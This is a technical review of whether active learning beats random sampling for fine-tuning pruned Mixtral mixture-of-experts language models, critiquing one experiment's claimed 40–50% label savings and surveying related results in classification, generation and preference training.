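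Binary search needs few labels because one label reveals many others, but this does not always happen, even with perfect annotators. Suppose the positive inputs form a short stretch in the middle of the line that contains 2% of the pool. Binary search can find the two ends of the stretch only after random labelling has found a positive input, which takes about 50 labels on average and more if the stretch is shorter. Settles cites a result by Sanjoy Dasgupta for linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight boundary. In the worst case, they need on the order of 1/ε labels with active learning, the same as with random sampling.

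Noisy labels can limit active learning even more. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, describe an extreme case from a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen, in which every example is the same input and 51% of annotators label it positive while 49% label it negative. Finding the majority answer means detecting a lean of ε from an even split, which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, or 10,000 when ε is 0.01, as it is here. Active learning cannot reduce this number because there is no other input to choose.

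Label noise is a problem when annotators are close to evenly split on an input. If they give the wrong answer 25% of the time, asking several of them about each input and taking the majority answer soon reveals the right one. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that active learning still makes large savings under this kind of noise, as long as the best possible classifier is among those the model can represent.

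When that condition fails, the savings can disappear even if every label is correct. Suppose a model can represent only two classifiers, which disagree on half of all inputs. On those inputs, one is right 51% of the time and the other 49%. No single label can rule out either classifier, because both make many mistakes. It again takes thousands of labels to estimate which one is right more often.

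Both problems could arise with a pruned language model. Some film reviews are mixed enough that annotators disagree about them, and a pruned model may be unable to represent the best classifier even if the original could. But these are worst-case results, and a network with billions of weights can represent far more than two fixed classifiers. The results show that there is no reason to expect savings like those of binary search, but they can't be used to predict how large the savings will be.

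More recent theory is more favourable to active learning. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that the best possible active learning method always needs fewer labels than random sampling once the target error is close enough to the lowest error the model can reach. This holds with noisy labels and for any set of classifiers. The fraction of random sampling's labels that active learning needs is proportional to that lowest error, so the advantage is about twice as large when the best classifier makes 5% errors as when it makes 10%. For a fixed lowest error, the number of labels can still grow with 1/ε², where ε is the gap between the target error and the lowest error. Random sampling grows at the same rate, so the saving is a constant factor rather than an exponential one. The proof uses a new algorithm designed to achieve this bound and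 does not cover uncertainty sampling.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy also restore the exponential savings, by letting the classifier decline to answer. Each refusal counts as slightly less than the 0.50 errors a random guess makes on average, for example 0.49. In the example with the 51–49 split, the classifier can decline without using any labels. For thresholds on a line, the number of labels needed then grows only with the square of log(1/ε), whatever the data look like.

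If a model has correctly learned that a certain kind of review divides annotators evenly, it gives such reviews the highest possible entropy, so uncertainty sampling keeps requesting labels for them. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and describes it as common in active learning.

### Scoring the pool with a damaged model

Uncertainty scores depend on the model's probabilities, which here come from the damaged model that the labels are supposed to repair. Salim and colleagues measured some of the damage, including poorer instruction following and looping answers. Its effects on uncertainty sampling are inferred from how the scores work, not measured.

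Ranking reviews by entropy can miss those that the model gets confidently wrong. Suppose pruning has removed the model's ability to recognise sarcasm, and it now gives sarcastic negative reviews a 0.95 probability of being positive. Their entropy is only 0.29 bits, so they stay near the bottom of the ranking and annotators may never see them. If they make up 5% of the pool, a random sample of 2,000 reviews would contain about 100 of them. Choosing part of every batch at random would therefore be a cheap safeguard.

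High entropy is also hard to interpret. For tasks where the answer is a number, Settles describes splitting prediction error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is variation in the correct answer itself, bias is error from what the model cannot represent, and variance is error from having seen one particular set of training examples. More labels reduce only the variance. By analogy, a pruned model may have high entropy because the review is ambiguous, because the model has lost a capacity that fine-tuning cannot replace, or because it needs a few more examples. Labelling the review is worthwhile only in the last case, but the entropy could be the same in all three. Running the original model on the same review would help identify ambiguity, because an ambiguous review should make that model uncertain too.

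A broken output format can also raise entropy. A common way to get class probabilities from a language model is to take the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word and rescale them to sum to one. Suppose a pruned model tends to ramble instead of answering, and gives the two words probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Rescaling turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, with an entropy of 0.92 bits, which moves the review towards the top of the ranking. Training on its label would do little to improve how the model classifies film reviews and would mainly teach it the expected answer format, which it could learn equally well from any other labelled review.

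Training first on a small random batch should repair much of the format before the scores are used to choose examples. Jukić and Šnajder start with 100 randomly chosen labelled examples, although their models are not pruned. Adding a separate classification layer would avoid the format problem, but the layer would start untrained, so its first scores would be a poor guide to which examples to label.

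### Uncertainty over a whole summary

A summary or other long output has no short list of classes over which to compute entropy. The model produces a probability for each token, and researchers have to choose how to combine them. In this invented example, a model has summarised three articles. The surprisal of a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits.

| Summary | Token probabilities | Total surprisal | Average per token | Lowest token probability |
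|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 tokens at 0.80 | 3.2 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.80 |
| B | 30 tokens at 0.90 | 4.6 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.90 |
| C | 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.20 | 2.6 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.20 |

Each measure selects a different article. The total selects B, largely because B is the longest, and the average selects A. The lowest token probability selects C, which would be the best choice if the doubtful token were a name or number that the model had got wrong, but a poor one if the token were just one of two synonyms that would both fit.

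An article has many good summaries, and a model that spreads its probability over several of them scores as uncertain on all three measures, even if the summaries all mean the same thing. An alternative is to generate several summaries and check whether they agree in content, but this takes several times as much computation.

Pruning may also complicate selection, because once a text has begun to repeat itself, a language model usually gives the next repetition a high probability. The average surprisal of a repetitive answer can therefore be very low, so active learning would rank some of the worst outputs as the most certain. This effect on selection is again an inference. Guha Neogi and colleagues also test active learning on summaries, but they define their entropy score only for classification and do not explain how they compute uncertainty for a summary.

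### Costs beyond the label count

Active learning needs more computation than random sampling, and the amount depends heavily on the batch size. Suppose a pool contains 100,000 inputs and the developer can label 6,000 of them. Jukić and Šnajder add 50 labels per round, which would mean 120 rounds and nearly 12 million runs of the model to score the inputs. They also retrain from the original weights each round, on all the labels collected so far. One pass through the data in every round would add up to 363,000 training examples, compared with 6,000 if the developer labels randomly chosen inputs and trains once. Batches of 1,000 would take six rounds, about 585,000 scoring runs and 21,000 training examples per pass. But larger batches can contain more redundant examples, and the model's scores are further out of date by the end of each batch.

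Training for less time in each round saves computation but can remove the benefit of active learning. In Jukić and Šnajder's tests, it did no better than random sampling when they trained for only five passes per round.

Developers need additional labelled examples to decide when to stop active learning. The examples it selects cannot serve as a test set because they over-represent difficult inputs, so the developer also needs to label a separate random sample. Jukić and Šnajder point out that many experiments use such a validation set without counting the labelling effort it would require in practice, even though active learning is meant to avoid that effort.

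Validation labels can add a lot to the cost. In the invented example from the first section, active learning reached 84% accuracy with 6,000 labels, and random sampling needed 8,000. Measuring that accuracy to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes about 5,200 validation labels. If both teams pay for them, the totals are 11,200 and 13,200 labels, and the saving falls from 25% to 15%. A smaller validation set costs less but makes the stopping point less reliable, because with 500 labels the margin of error is about three points.

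Developers can also decide when to stop labelling by looking for signs that do not need labels, such as a model's confidence levelling off. According to Jukić and Šnajder, such rules have not caught on because they often need tuning for each task. They proposed a rule based on how smooth the model's internal representations are, and tested it on BERT and ELECTRA, two language models that are tiny by current standards. Smoothness may behave differently in a pruned model.

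The extra cost of labelling difficult inputs can also cancel the saving. Settles reports that, in an analysis of four datasets with measured annotation costs, active learning could do no better than random selection if it ignored differences in cost. Dividing the uncertainty score by the expected cost did not work for extracting information from text, though another study had some success with it when labelling parts of speech.

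Finally, labels chosen for one model may be less useful for another. Settles cites evidence of this from programs that analyse sentence structure. If the same applies to pruned models, a developer who later decides to keep four experts per layer instead of two may find that the labels collected for the smaller model suit the larger one poorly. A random sample avoids this problem because it does not depend on any one model's errors.

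## The direct comparison on pruned Mixtral models

Theory and results from small classifiers don't establish how much active learning helps a pruned language model. Only one experiment seems to have compared it with random sampling on such a model. Guha Neogi and colleagues cut Mixtral 8x7B down to two experts per layer, fine-tuned it on examples chosen by each method, and concluded that active learning does as well or better with up to 40–50% fewer labels. On two of their three datasets, active learning scored higher with fewer labels. But they did not measure how many labels it saves at equal accuracy, and their results on the third dataset are hard to reconcile with those on the other two.

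### How the experiment worked

The researchers pruned Mixtral 8x7B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B to test how easily someone could reuse an MoE model without permission, but they report recovery results only for the smaller model. They also mention runs on Switch Transformers, an older family of MoE models, but give no results.

GLUE, the first dataset, is a collection of language-understanding tests. Three of them were used here. In SST-2, a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The researchers report one accuracy figure for all three, presumably an average. The second dataset, XSum, consists of news articles with one-sentence summaries. ROUGE scores measure how much a model's summary overlaps with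 the reference summary, in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both (ROUGE-L). The third dataset, WikiText-103, tests how well a model predicts Wikipedia text.

To decide which experts to keep, the researchers ran part of each dataset through the model and added up the router weights that each expert received. The weights for each token sum to one, so the experts in a layer that processes 1,000 tokens receive a total weight of 1,000. An expert that receives 190 has a share of 0.19, compared with 0.125 if all eight experts had equal shares. The researchers kept the four, two or one experts with the highest shares. This selection requires no labels. They describe ranking experts either within each layer or across the whole model, but do not state which they did. Keeping only two experts in the whole model would leave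 at least 30 of Mixtral 8x7B's 32 layers with none, so they presumably ranked them within layers.

Mixtral uses two experts per token, so if a layer has only two left, every token passes through both, and the router only sets how much weight each expert's output gets. The pruned model is effectively an ordinary model with about 13 billion parameters. In *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the same cut and found that memory use fell from 88.6 GB to 25.6 GB. The model ran only 1.18 times as fast, because each token still passes through as many experts as before.

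To restore the pruned models, Guha Neogi and colleagues used the active-learning loop and the random baseline described in the previous section, with entropy as the uncertainty score.

### Scores before and after recovery

On GLUE, the random-sampling run used 10,000 labels and the active-learning run used 6,000. On XSum, random sampling used 20,000 summaries and active learning used 12,000. The last two rows of the table show the recovered fraction, calculated from the published scores.

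| Mixtral 8x7B | GLUE accuracy | XSum ROUGE-1 | XSum ROUGE-2 | XSum ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.1 | 44.5 | 21.6 | 36.7 |
| Two experts per layer, no fine-tuning | 78.9 | 39.8 | 18.2 | 30.9 |
| After random sampling | 82.1 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 33.0 |
| After active learning | 83.9 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 34.8 |
| Recovered fraction, random sampling | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Recovered fraction, active learning | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

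On both datasets, active learning recovered about two-thirds of the performance lost to pruning, while random sampling recovered 36% to 47%. The paper describes the ROUGE-L score as nearly restored, although about a third of the loss remains.

Other work on Mixtral has produced similar recovered fractions. *MoE-Pruner* (2024) reports that setting half of Mixtral 8x7B's individual weights to zero lowered its average accuracy from 69.16 to 67.23. Training the pruned model's experts to imitate the original ones raised the average to 68.40, a recovered fraction of 0.61. However, pruning had lowered the average by less than two points.

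Pruning the larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, to two experts per layer lowered its GLUE accuracy from 88.5 to 81.0. Both it and the smaller model kept about 92% of their original accuracy. Guha Neogi and colleagues consider the larger model slightly more robust because it scored higher than the smaller one with the same number of experts, but it also scored higher before pruning.

### Where the 40–50% comes from

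The 40% saving is the difference between the two budgets. Active learning had 6,000 labels compared with 10,000 on GLUE, 12,000 compared with 20,000 on XSum, and 30,000 tokens compared with 50,000 on WikiText-103. The researchers probably fixed these budgets in advance and recorded the final scores, because measuring how many labels each method needs to reach a given score would be very unlikely to produce a ratio of exactly 0.6 on all three datasets. None of their tables contains a saving of 50%.

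Active learning may need over 40% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same score. On GLUE, active learning reached 83.9 with 6,000 labels, while random sampling reached 82.1 with 10,000. Unless the random run peaked earlier and then declined, it would have needed more than 10,000 labels to reach 83.9. It might never reach that score, so these results don't set an upper limit on the saving. The same reasoning applies to XSum.

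The saving in labels at the lower score of 82.1 is unknown, because both methods may have reached that score well before using all their labels, as the random team did in the invented example in the first section.

Scores at intermediate label budgets would narrow this down. Guha Neogi and colleagues describe a curve of performance against label budget but publish only its end points. If both methods' scores rose linearly with the number of labels, active learning would save 62% of the labels on GLUE and 68% on XSum, whatever the target score. Learning curves usually flatten, however, so these figures only illustrate how far the true saving could be from 40%.

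The paper also does not state whether the 10,000 and 6,000 GLUE labels cover all three tests together or each test separately. If they cover each test separately, the totals would be 30,000 and 18,000. The ratio would stay the same, but the labelling cost would triple.

### The results on WikiText-103

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and better predictions lower it. Guha Neogi and colleagues rescale perplexity so that each original model scores 100, and write that lower is better, but they do not give the formula. The table shows their figures for Mixtral 8x7B and what each would mean for the actual perplexity under two readings of the scale.

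| Mixtral 8x7B | Reported figure | Perplexity relative to the original, if lower is better | Perplexity relative to the original, if higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four experts | 88.7 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Two experts | 79.4 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| One expert | 65.3 | 0.65 | 1.53 |
| Two experts, after random sampling | 73.2 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Two experts, after active learning | 71.0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

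The same kind of pruning lowered the scores on GLUE and XSum, so it would be strange if it also made the model much better at predicting text. Yet if lower is better, every deletion improved the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. The version with a single expert per layer predicts it best and even beats the two-expert model after fine-tuning, which would mean that deleting another expert helps more than training. The researchers suggest that removing rarely used experts may act as "an implicit regularizer", meaning that it curbs overfitting.

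Results from other models make this reading even less plausible. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) switched off half the experts in five MoE models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a smaller collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose in every case, and even with the router weights handled as in training, the increases ranged from 1.4 to 73 times the original perplexity. The paper did not test Mixtral, and it chose the experts using general web text, which is a worse guide than text from the test domain. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) did test Mixtral, and found that skipping one of its eight experts at a time, chosen because it received few tokens, reduced performance. This suggests that little-used experts still contribute to performance.

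The other reading is that the figures measure how much of the original model's ability survives, so higher is better. One possible formula is the original perplexity divided by the new one, times 100. This reading fits the pruning results, since performance would decline as experts are removed. It also fits the researchers' inclusion of normalised perplexity among their measures of "knowledge retention". But it would mean that fine-tuning harmed the model, and that active learning harmed it more than random sampling did, because the figure fell from 79.4 to 73.2 with random sampling and to 71.0 with active learning.

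The researchers may have computed the figures differently before and after fine-tuning, although 79.4 appears as the starting point in both tables. It is impossible to tell without the raw perplexities. Either way, the dataset would add little to the case for active learning, since its text needs no labels. It also contains very little text for recovery. Chen and colleagues trained on at least 10,000 times as many tokens in their scaling-law study.

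### How the pruned models compare with others

The GLUE and XSum scores have no such contradiction, but the pruned model kept a surprisingly high 92% of its GLUE accuracy before any fine-tuning, despite losing three-quarters of its experts. Liu and colleagues made the same cut to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, and averaged its scores on ten tests of reading comprehension and reasoning. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) removed half the experts from the base version and used a different set of general tests. The table gives the share of the original score that each pruned model kept before fine-tuning.

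| Study and test | How the researchers chose experts | Four of eight kept | Two of eight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha Neogi and colleagues, GLUE | Share of router weight | 97% | 92% |
| Guha Neogi and colleagues, XSum ROUGE-L | Share of router weight | – | 84% |
| Liu and colleagues, ten tests | Router weight | 60% | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues, ten tests | How often the router picks the expert | 73% | 40% |
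| Liu and colleagues, ten tests | At random | 72% | 39% |
| Liu and colleagues, ten tests | Smallest change in each layer's output | 97% | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues, ten tests | Search for the best-scoring combination | 113% | 96% |
| *Not All Experts are Equal*, general tests | Smallest change in each layer's output | 89% | – |

Liu and colleagues' router-weight criterion is close to the one Guha Neogi and colleagues used, yet the two-expert model it produced kept only 38% of the unpruned model's score. Choosing experts at random worked just as well. On Mixtral 8x22B, when Liu and colleagues kept the two experts that the router selected most often, the model scored zero on all five tests they ran, whereas two random experts averaged 15.1. Guha Neogi and colleagues left out random selection because they considered their own criterion strictly stronger.

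Router weight may be a poor guide in Mixtral. Jiang and colleagues report that the choice of expert seems to follow syntax more than subject matter, so the router may favour much the same experts whatever the task. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that Mixtral spreads its tokens more evenly over its experts than two other MoE models do, and that its accuracy drops sooner when experts are skipped. *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports better results on Mixtral from comparing the experts' outputs than from counting how often the router picks them. Guha Neogi and colleagues, by contrast, write that standard training tends to produce a few specialist experts with high shares, but their tables do not include the shares, so readers cannot check whether this holds for Mixtral.

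Part of the gap probably comes from scoring. Liu and colleagues had the model write its answer and searched the text for it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, their two-expert model scored 1.8% when they chose experts by router weight. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must usually have failed to produce a recognisable answer. *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that dropping experts mainly hurts a model's ability to follow instructions, and that a few worked examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning, restore much of the performance. Guha Neogi and colleagues do not describe their scoring. If they compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", their model could not fail in this way, and pruning would look less damaging.

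They also do not explain what happens to a token whose preferred expert has been removed. The model can send the token to a surviving expert or leave out the removed expert's contribution. In Granite-3.1-3B, one of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, removing the same experts raised perplexity from 7.89 to 44 with the first option and to 113 with the second.

Active learning adds little while a pruned model is relearning the answer format, since any labelled examples can teach that. It can help more when the model still answers in the right format but has lost finer distinctions. A reduction in the labels needed, measured on a model that kept 92% of its accuracy, might therefore not carry over to one that kept 38%.

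Labels can also be used to choose which experts to keep, as in the last method Liu and colleagues compared. They tried many combinations of experts, scored each on a small set of labelled training examples, and bred new combinations from the best ones. With two experts left per layer, the pruned model kept 96% of the original model's score without any fine-tuning. With four, it scored higher than the original, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be because the router works better with fewer experts to choose from. Some of the loss that Guha Neogi and colleagues repaired with thousands of labels may therefore have been avoidable. The search takes a lot of computation, and nobody seems to have compared the two uses of labels directly.

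### Missing controls and repeated runs

Active learning finished 1.8 points ahead of random sampling on both GLUE and ROUGE-L. Guha Neogi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so chance could account for some or all of the gap.

*OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much XSum scores can vary between runs. It ran each model three times, and the average ROUGE-L scores of the smaller models, such as Mistral-7B, have standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for a single run and about 1.8 for the difference between two runs, which is as large as the gap between the two methods. The comparison is loose, because the scores varied just as much for models without fine-tuning, so the variation may come from how those models generated summaries. The Mixtral runs could have been more stable.

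The two models may also have received different amounts of training. The active-learning model trained after every batch of new labels. If the random-sampling model trained only once, at the end, it had fewer training steps, and some of active learning's lead could come from the extra training. The researchers do not report the number of steps, the learning rate or the batch size for either method, or whether they updated only the surviving experts or some shared weights too.

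They also did not fine-tune the original model on the same labels, so the recovered fractions may include ordinary learning of the task. Suppose the original would have reached 90.0 on GLUE after training on the same 6,000 examples. The pruned model, at 83.9, would then trail it by 6.1 points, compared with 7.2 before either was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning would have closed only 15% of the gap, compared with a recovered fraction of 69%.

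*SEER-MoE* (2024) includes this control for a milder change to Mixtral 8x7B. It kept all eight experts but used one per token instead of two, which lowered the model's score by 8.2 points on SST5, a test of sorting film-review sentences into five grades. Fine-tuning both versions narrowed the gap to 2.8 points (50.8 against 53.6), removing about two-thirds of the disadvantage. A large genuine recovery on GLUE is therefore plausible, but a model that has lost six of its eight experts may recover less.

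### What remains of the result

Later work has not resolved these questions. The 2025 Lock-LLM Workshop at NeurIPS, a one-day meeting on preventing the unauthorised use of language models, included the study in its programme. Guha Neogi and colleagues posted the paper in November 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026. They make a bolder claim for their proposed defences in the workshop abstract than in the posted one, but neither abstract mentions the saving in labels. No replication or public review seems to exist. The only known citation is by Cheng and colleagues, who list the paper among studies without recovery training, although recovery training is a large part of it.

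Some criticisms of the GLUE and XSum results weaken the case for active learning more than others. A poor choice of experts or an original model without fine-tuning affects both methods alike, so it makes the recovered fractions hard to interpret but does not explain why active learning did better. Chance or unequal training could explain it. Active learning did better on both datasets, but this is only mild reassurance, because it would happen one time in four even if neither method were better. The three ROUGE scores come from the same summaries, so they count as one result.

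Choosing examples by entropy therefore seems not to have hurt this pruned model, and probably helped it, despite the smaller budget. The evidence for a 40% saving is much weaker. A better test would repeat each method several times with the same number of training steps and record the score after every thousand labels. Researchers can simulate the labelling with the answers already in GLUE and XSum, so the test would mainly require computing time.

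## Whether active learning beats random sampling for language models

If active learning saves 40% of the labels, random sampling needs two-thirds more labels to reach the same score. The Mixtral experiment cannot show whether that saving is typical, but researchers have often compared the two methods on unpruned models. Active learning has worked best in text classification, although the gains depend on how the model is trained. In text generation, one study implies savings of 25% to 50%, while others find almost no advantage.

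### Text classification

Active learning can help most when one class is rare. If 2% of the messages in a pool are threats, a random sample of 500 contains about 10. A model that has been trained on a few threats will label most messages harmless with high confidence and make low-confidence predictions for a small group. If a fifth of that group are threats, labelling 500 messages from it finds about 100, while random sampling would take 5,000 labels to find as many. Ein-Dor and colleagues tested active learning with few labels and skewed classes in 2020, and found that it could improve BERT's results. It could not have helped much in this way in the Mixtral experiment, because the classes in the three GLUE tests used there are roughly equal in size.

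When classes are common, other factors have more influence on the result, especially the training procedure. Jukić and Šnajder compared five active-learning methods with random sampling on BERT and ELECTRA. The tasks were to sort questions by type, sort news stories by topic, and tell subjective sentences about films from objective ones. They allowed 1,000 labels for the easier datasets and 2,000 for the harder ones. Active learning had no advantage when the models made five training passes per round. All five methods consistently beat random sampling when the models were first trained on the task's unlabelled texts and then made fifteen passes per round. They conclude that how a model is trained matters more than which selection method it uses.

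The extra training needs only unlabelled text, since the model just learns to fill in missing words. For a pruned model, a similar step would also serve as recovery training, so a developer could do it before paying for any labels. It might also make the model's uncertainty scores more reliable, but that is a guess based on two small, unpruned models.

Active learning does not reliably beat random sampling even when there are few labels. *ALPET* (2025) tested it on models that decide whether a Wikipedia sentence needs a citation, in languages with little training data. Several methods sometimes beat random sampling, but which ones did varied with the language and the number of labels, and the gains were often marginal.

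The largest recent claim comes from Google Research (2025), which announced a 10,000-fold reduction in training data in work on classifying unsafe advertisements. According to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a language model first labels a large pool of examples. A clustering step then finds regions where examples with opposite labels lie close together, and experts label examples from those regions. The team fine-tunes the model on the expert labels and repeats the process five or six times. In the experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts improved by 55–65%.

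That is a reduction by a factor of roughly 220 to 400, and the factor of 10,000 refers to production systems. The labelling would still cost less if an expert label were 200 times the price of a crowd label. But the comparison changed both which examples were labelled and who labelled them. Crowd workers may repeatedly misread an advertising policy in the same way, and a model trained on 100,000 of their labels would learn the mistake. A few hundred randomly chosen examples with expert labels might have corrected it just as well. joejoe1313 credits the selection, but without such a control group we can't tell how much of the gain the selection produced.

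### Text generation

*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports a result that favours active learning for generated text. A small student model learns from a larger teacher model's answers, and the selection method chooses which questions the teacher answers next. The study compares the methods at equal performance, using whole learning curves, including one for GSM8K. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more training examples than the best selection methods, so those methods saved 25% to 50%. A saving of 40% is within that range.

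However, the range describes the best methods. A developer has to choose a method before knowing which will work best, and so should expect a smaller saving on average. Active learning in this study also reduced the work of a teacher model rather than a person, though this may not affect how useful the selected questions are.

Other comparisons are much less encouraging. Perlitz and colleagues (2023) found that active learning did not beat random sampling on text-generation tasks with 100 to 500 labelled examples. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues repeated the test on translation in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026), using Flan-T5 Base, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They fine-tuned each model on sentences from a pool of 10,000 to translate English into Afrikaans, German or Filipino. They ran each of six selection methods three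 times and scored the translations from 0 to 100 with ChrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation in short sequences of characters.

The table shows their results for 100 labels. The last column shows the result of whichever of the six methods did best, which a developer could not know in advance.

| Model and target language | Random sampling | Entropy minus random | Best of six minus random |
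|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Afrikaans | 7.28 | −1.46 | +1.10 |
| Flan-T5, German | 42.46 | +0.35 | +0.72 |
| Flan-T5, Filipino | 31.2 | −12.5 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1, Afrikaans | 67.74 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Llama 3.1, German | 74.56 | −0.03 | +0.34 |
| Llama 3.1, Filipino | 63.70 | −0.49 | +0.82 |
| Gemma 2, Afrikaans | 58.05 | +1.45 | +1.99 |
| Gemma 2, German | 68.20 | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| Gemma 2, Filipino | 58.32 | +0.81 | +1.06 |

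Entropy did better than random sampling in four of the nine cases and worse in five. Across all six methods, active learning had the higher average in 27 of 54 comparisons. Excluding Flan-T5 and one failed run, its average margin over random sampling was about +0.2 points, with margins ranging from −1.0 to +2.0. The average margin was close to zero for Llama and about half a point for Gemma.

Flores and colleagues count seven of the 54 comparisons as significant wins for active learning. With three runs on each side, a win is significant by their test only if all three active-learning runs beat all three random runs. Chance alone would produce that in one comparison out of 20, or about 2.7 of the 54. Seven is more than that, but five of the seven involve Afrikaans. For each model and language, all the active-learning methods are also compared with the same three random runs, so one unlucky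 set of random runs could account for several wins. The results with 500 labels were similar.

All six methods did 4 to 12 points worse than random sampling for Flan-T5 on Filipino. Flan-T5 is the weakest of the three models, and a weak model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to what it should learn. If so, pruned models could have the same problem. But Flan-T5 showed no such pattern on German, and some of the Filipino scores varied by around 10 points between runs.

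To find out why active learning did so little, Flores and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 random sets of 100 sentences and checked whether sets with more uncertain or more varied sentences led to better translations. Hardly any of the correlations differed reliably from zero. Eleven measures of uncertainty and diversity together explained between 5% and 15% of the variation in scores. That is about what chance would produce, since eleven columns of random numbers would explain about 11% on average with 100 sets.

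This is weaker evidence against active learning than it looks. The random sets were much alike, because the average uncertainty of 100 randomly chosen sentences varies only a tenth as much as the uncertainty of single sentences. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, nearly every random set averages within 0.3 standard deviations of the pool's average, while the 100 most uncertain sentences out of 10,000 average about 2.7 standard deviations above it. The researchers used random sets so that the measures would vary widely, but the sets don't seem to have included any like those active learning would choose. The head-to-head scores in the table are better evidence.

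### Preference training

Active learning also did poorly in a later stage of training, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 10,000 examples per dataset. The models wrote several answers to each prompt. A judge marked the better answer in a selected pair, and the model then trained to favour answers of that kind. The judges were also models, up to GPT-5. The active method chose the prompts with the highest entropy and then, for each prompt, the pairs of answers that the model being trained rated furthest apart.

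Compared with random sampling, the active method did not significantly increase how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already taught these models most of what they need, so almost any sample is enough to steer them.

Their test did not isolate uncertainty sampling, because its second step favours pairs of answers that the model rates far apart, and those are pairs where it already has a firm preference. They tried no other active method, and they caution that much larger models might behave differently.

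One exception may matter for damaged models. When Gemma 2B was trained to avoid harmful answers, some of the random-sampling runs collapsed, and the model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With the active method, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The standard deviations for random sampling were 14 to 16 points, so a few collapsed runs caused most of the loss. A heavily pruned model might be similarly unstable, so active selection could be worth using for stability even if it saved no labels. Oh and colleagues found much smaller differences in their more stable models, and they don't recommend the method as a default.

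### Examples that are too hard to learn from

Uncertainty sampling assumes that a model learns most from difficult examples. Flores and colleagues tested this separately. They had each model translate the whole pool before any fine-tuning, sorted the sentences by translation score, and divided them into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 sentences from a single group. Sentences the model already translated well or fairly well produced the best results. The active-learning methods mostly chose sentences with scores between 10 and 60 and avoided the easiest ones.

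A sentence may score low because it is difficult or because its reference translation in the dataset is wrong, and training on a wrong translation teaches the model nothing useful. Karamcheti and colleagues described a related problem in 2021 in systems that answer questions about images. Active learning kept selecting groups of outliers that the models could not learn, such as questions that depend on outside knowledge. Examples that need an ability removed by pruning could become outliers of the same kind, even if the original model handled them easily.

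One remedy is to clean the pool before active learning starts. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (Azeemi, Qazi and Raza, 2026) proposes a filter called ActivePrune, which prunes examples from the pool rather than weights from the model. A simple statistical model of word sequences first scores every example by how surprising its text is, and the filter keeps the least surprising ones. Surprising text may be faulty, but it may also be valuable, so a language model with 2 billion parameters then evaluates some of the rejected examples and returns to the pool those that look like good training material. After each round, the filter adjusts its scores to favour texts unlike those that annotators have just labelled.

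Azeemi and colleagues tested the filter on classification with RoBERTa, and on translation and writing email subject lines with BART. Both models have fewer than 150 million parameters. In each of five rounds, active learning selected 1% of the dataset for labelling. It selected from the whole pool, a random quarter of it, or the quarter that the filter kept. The table shows the final scores on each task's usual scale.

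| Task | Selection method | Whole pool | Random quarter | Filtered quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Diversity | 25.20 | 25.00 | 28.97 |
| Translation | Uncertainty | 30.57 | 30.09 | 30.97 |
| Email subject lines | Diversity | 29.30 | 29.96 | 30.85 |
| Email subject lines | Uncertainty | 30.47 | 29.53 | 30.34 |
| Film reviews | Core-set | 93.01 | 92.99 | 93.15 |
| Film reviews | Uncertainty | 92.98 | 92.53 | 93.11 |
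| News topics | Core-set | 94.05 | 94.06 | 94.22 |
| News topics | Uncertainty | 94.40 | 94.08 | – |

The filtered quarter did better than the whole pool in six of the seven rows that have a score for both. The largest difference is in the first row, where the method selects sentences unlike those already labelled. When it selected from the whole pool, the score fell from 25.43 after the first round to 25.20 after the fifth, although the number of labelled sentences grew from about 2,200 to about 11,000. Azeemi and colleagues suspect that the filter helps by removing noisy examples, and this row fits that explanation.

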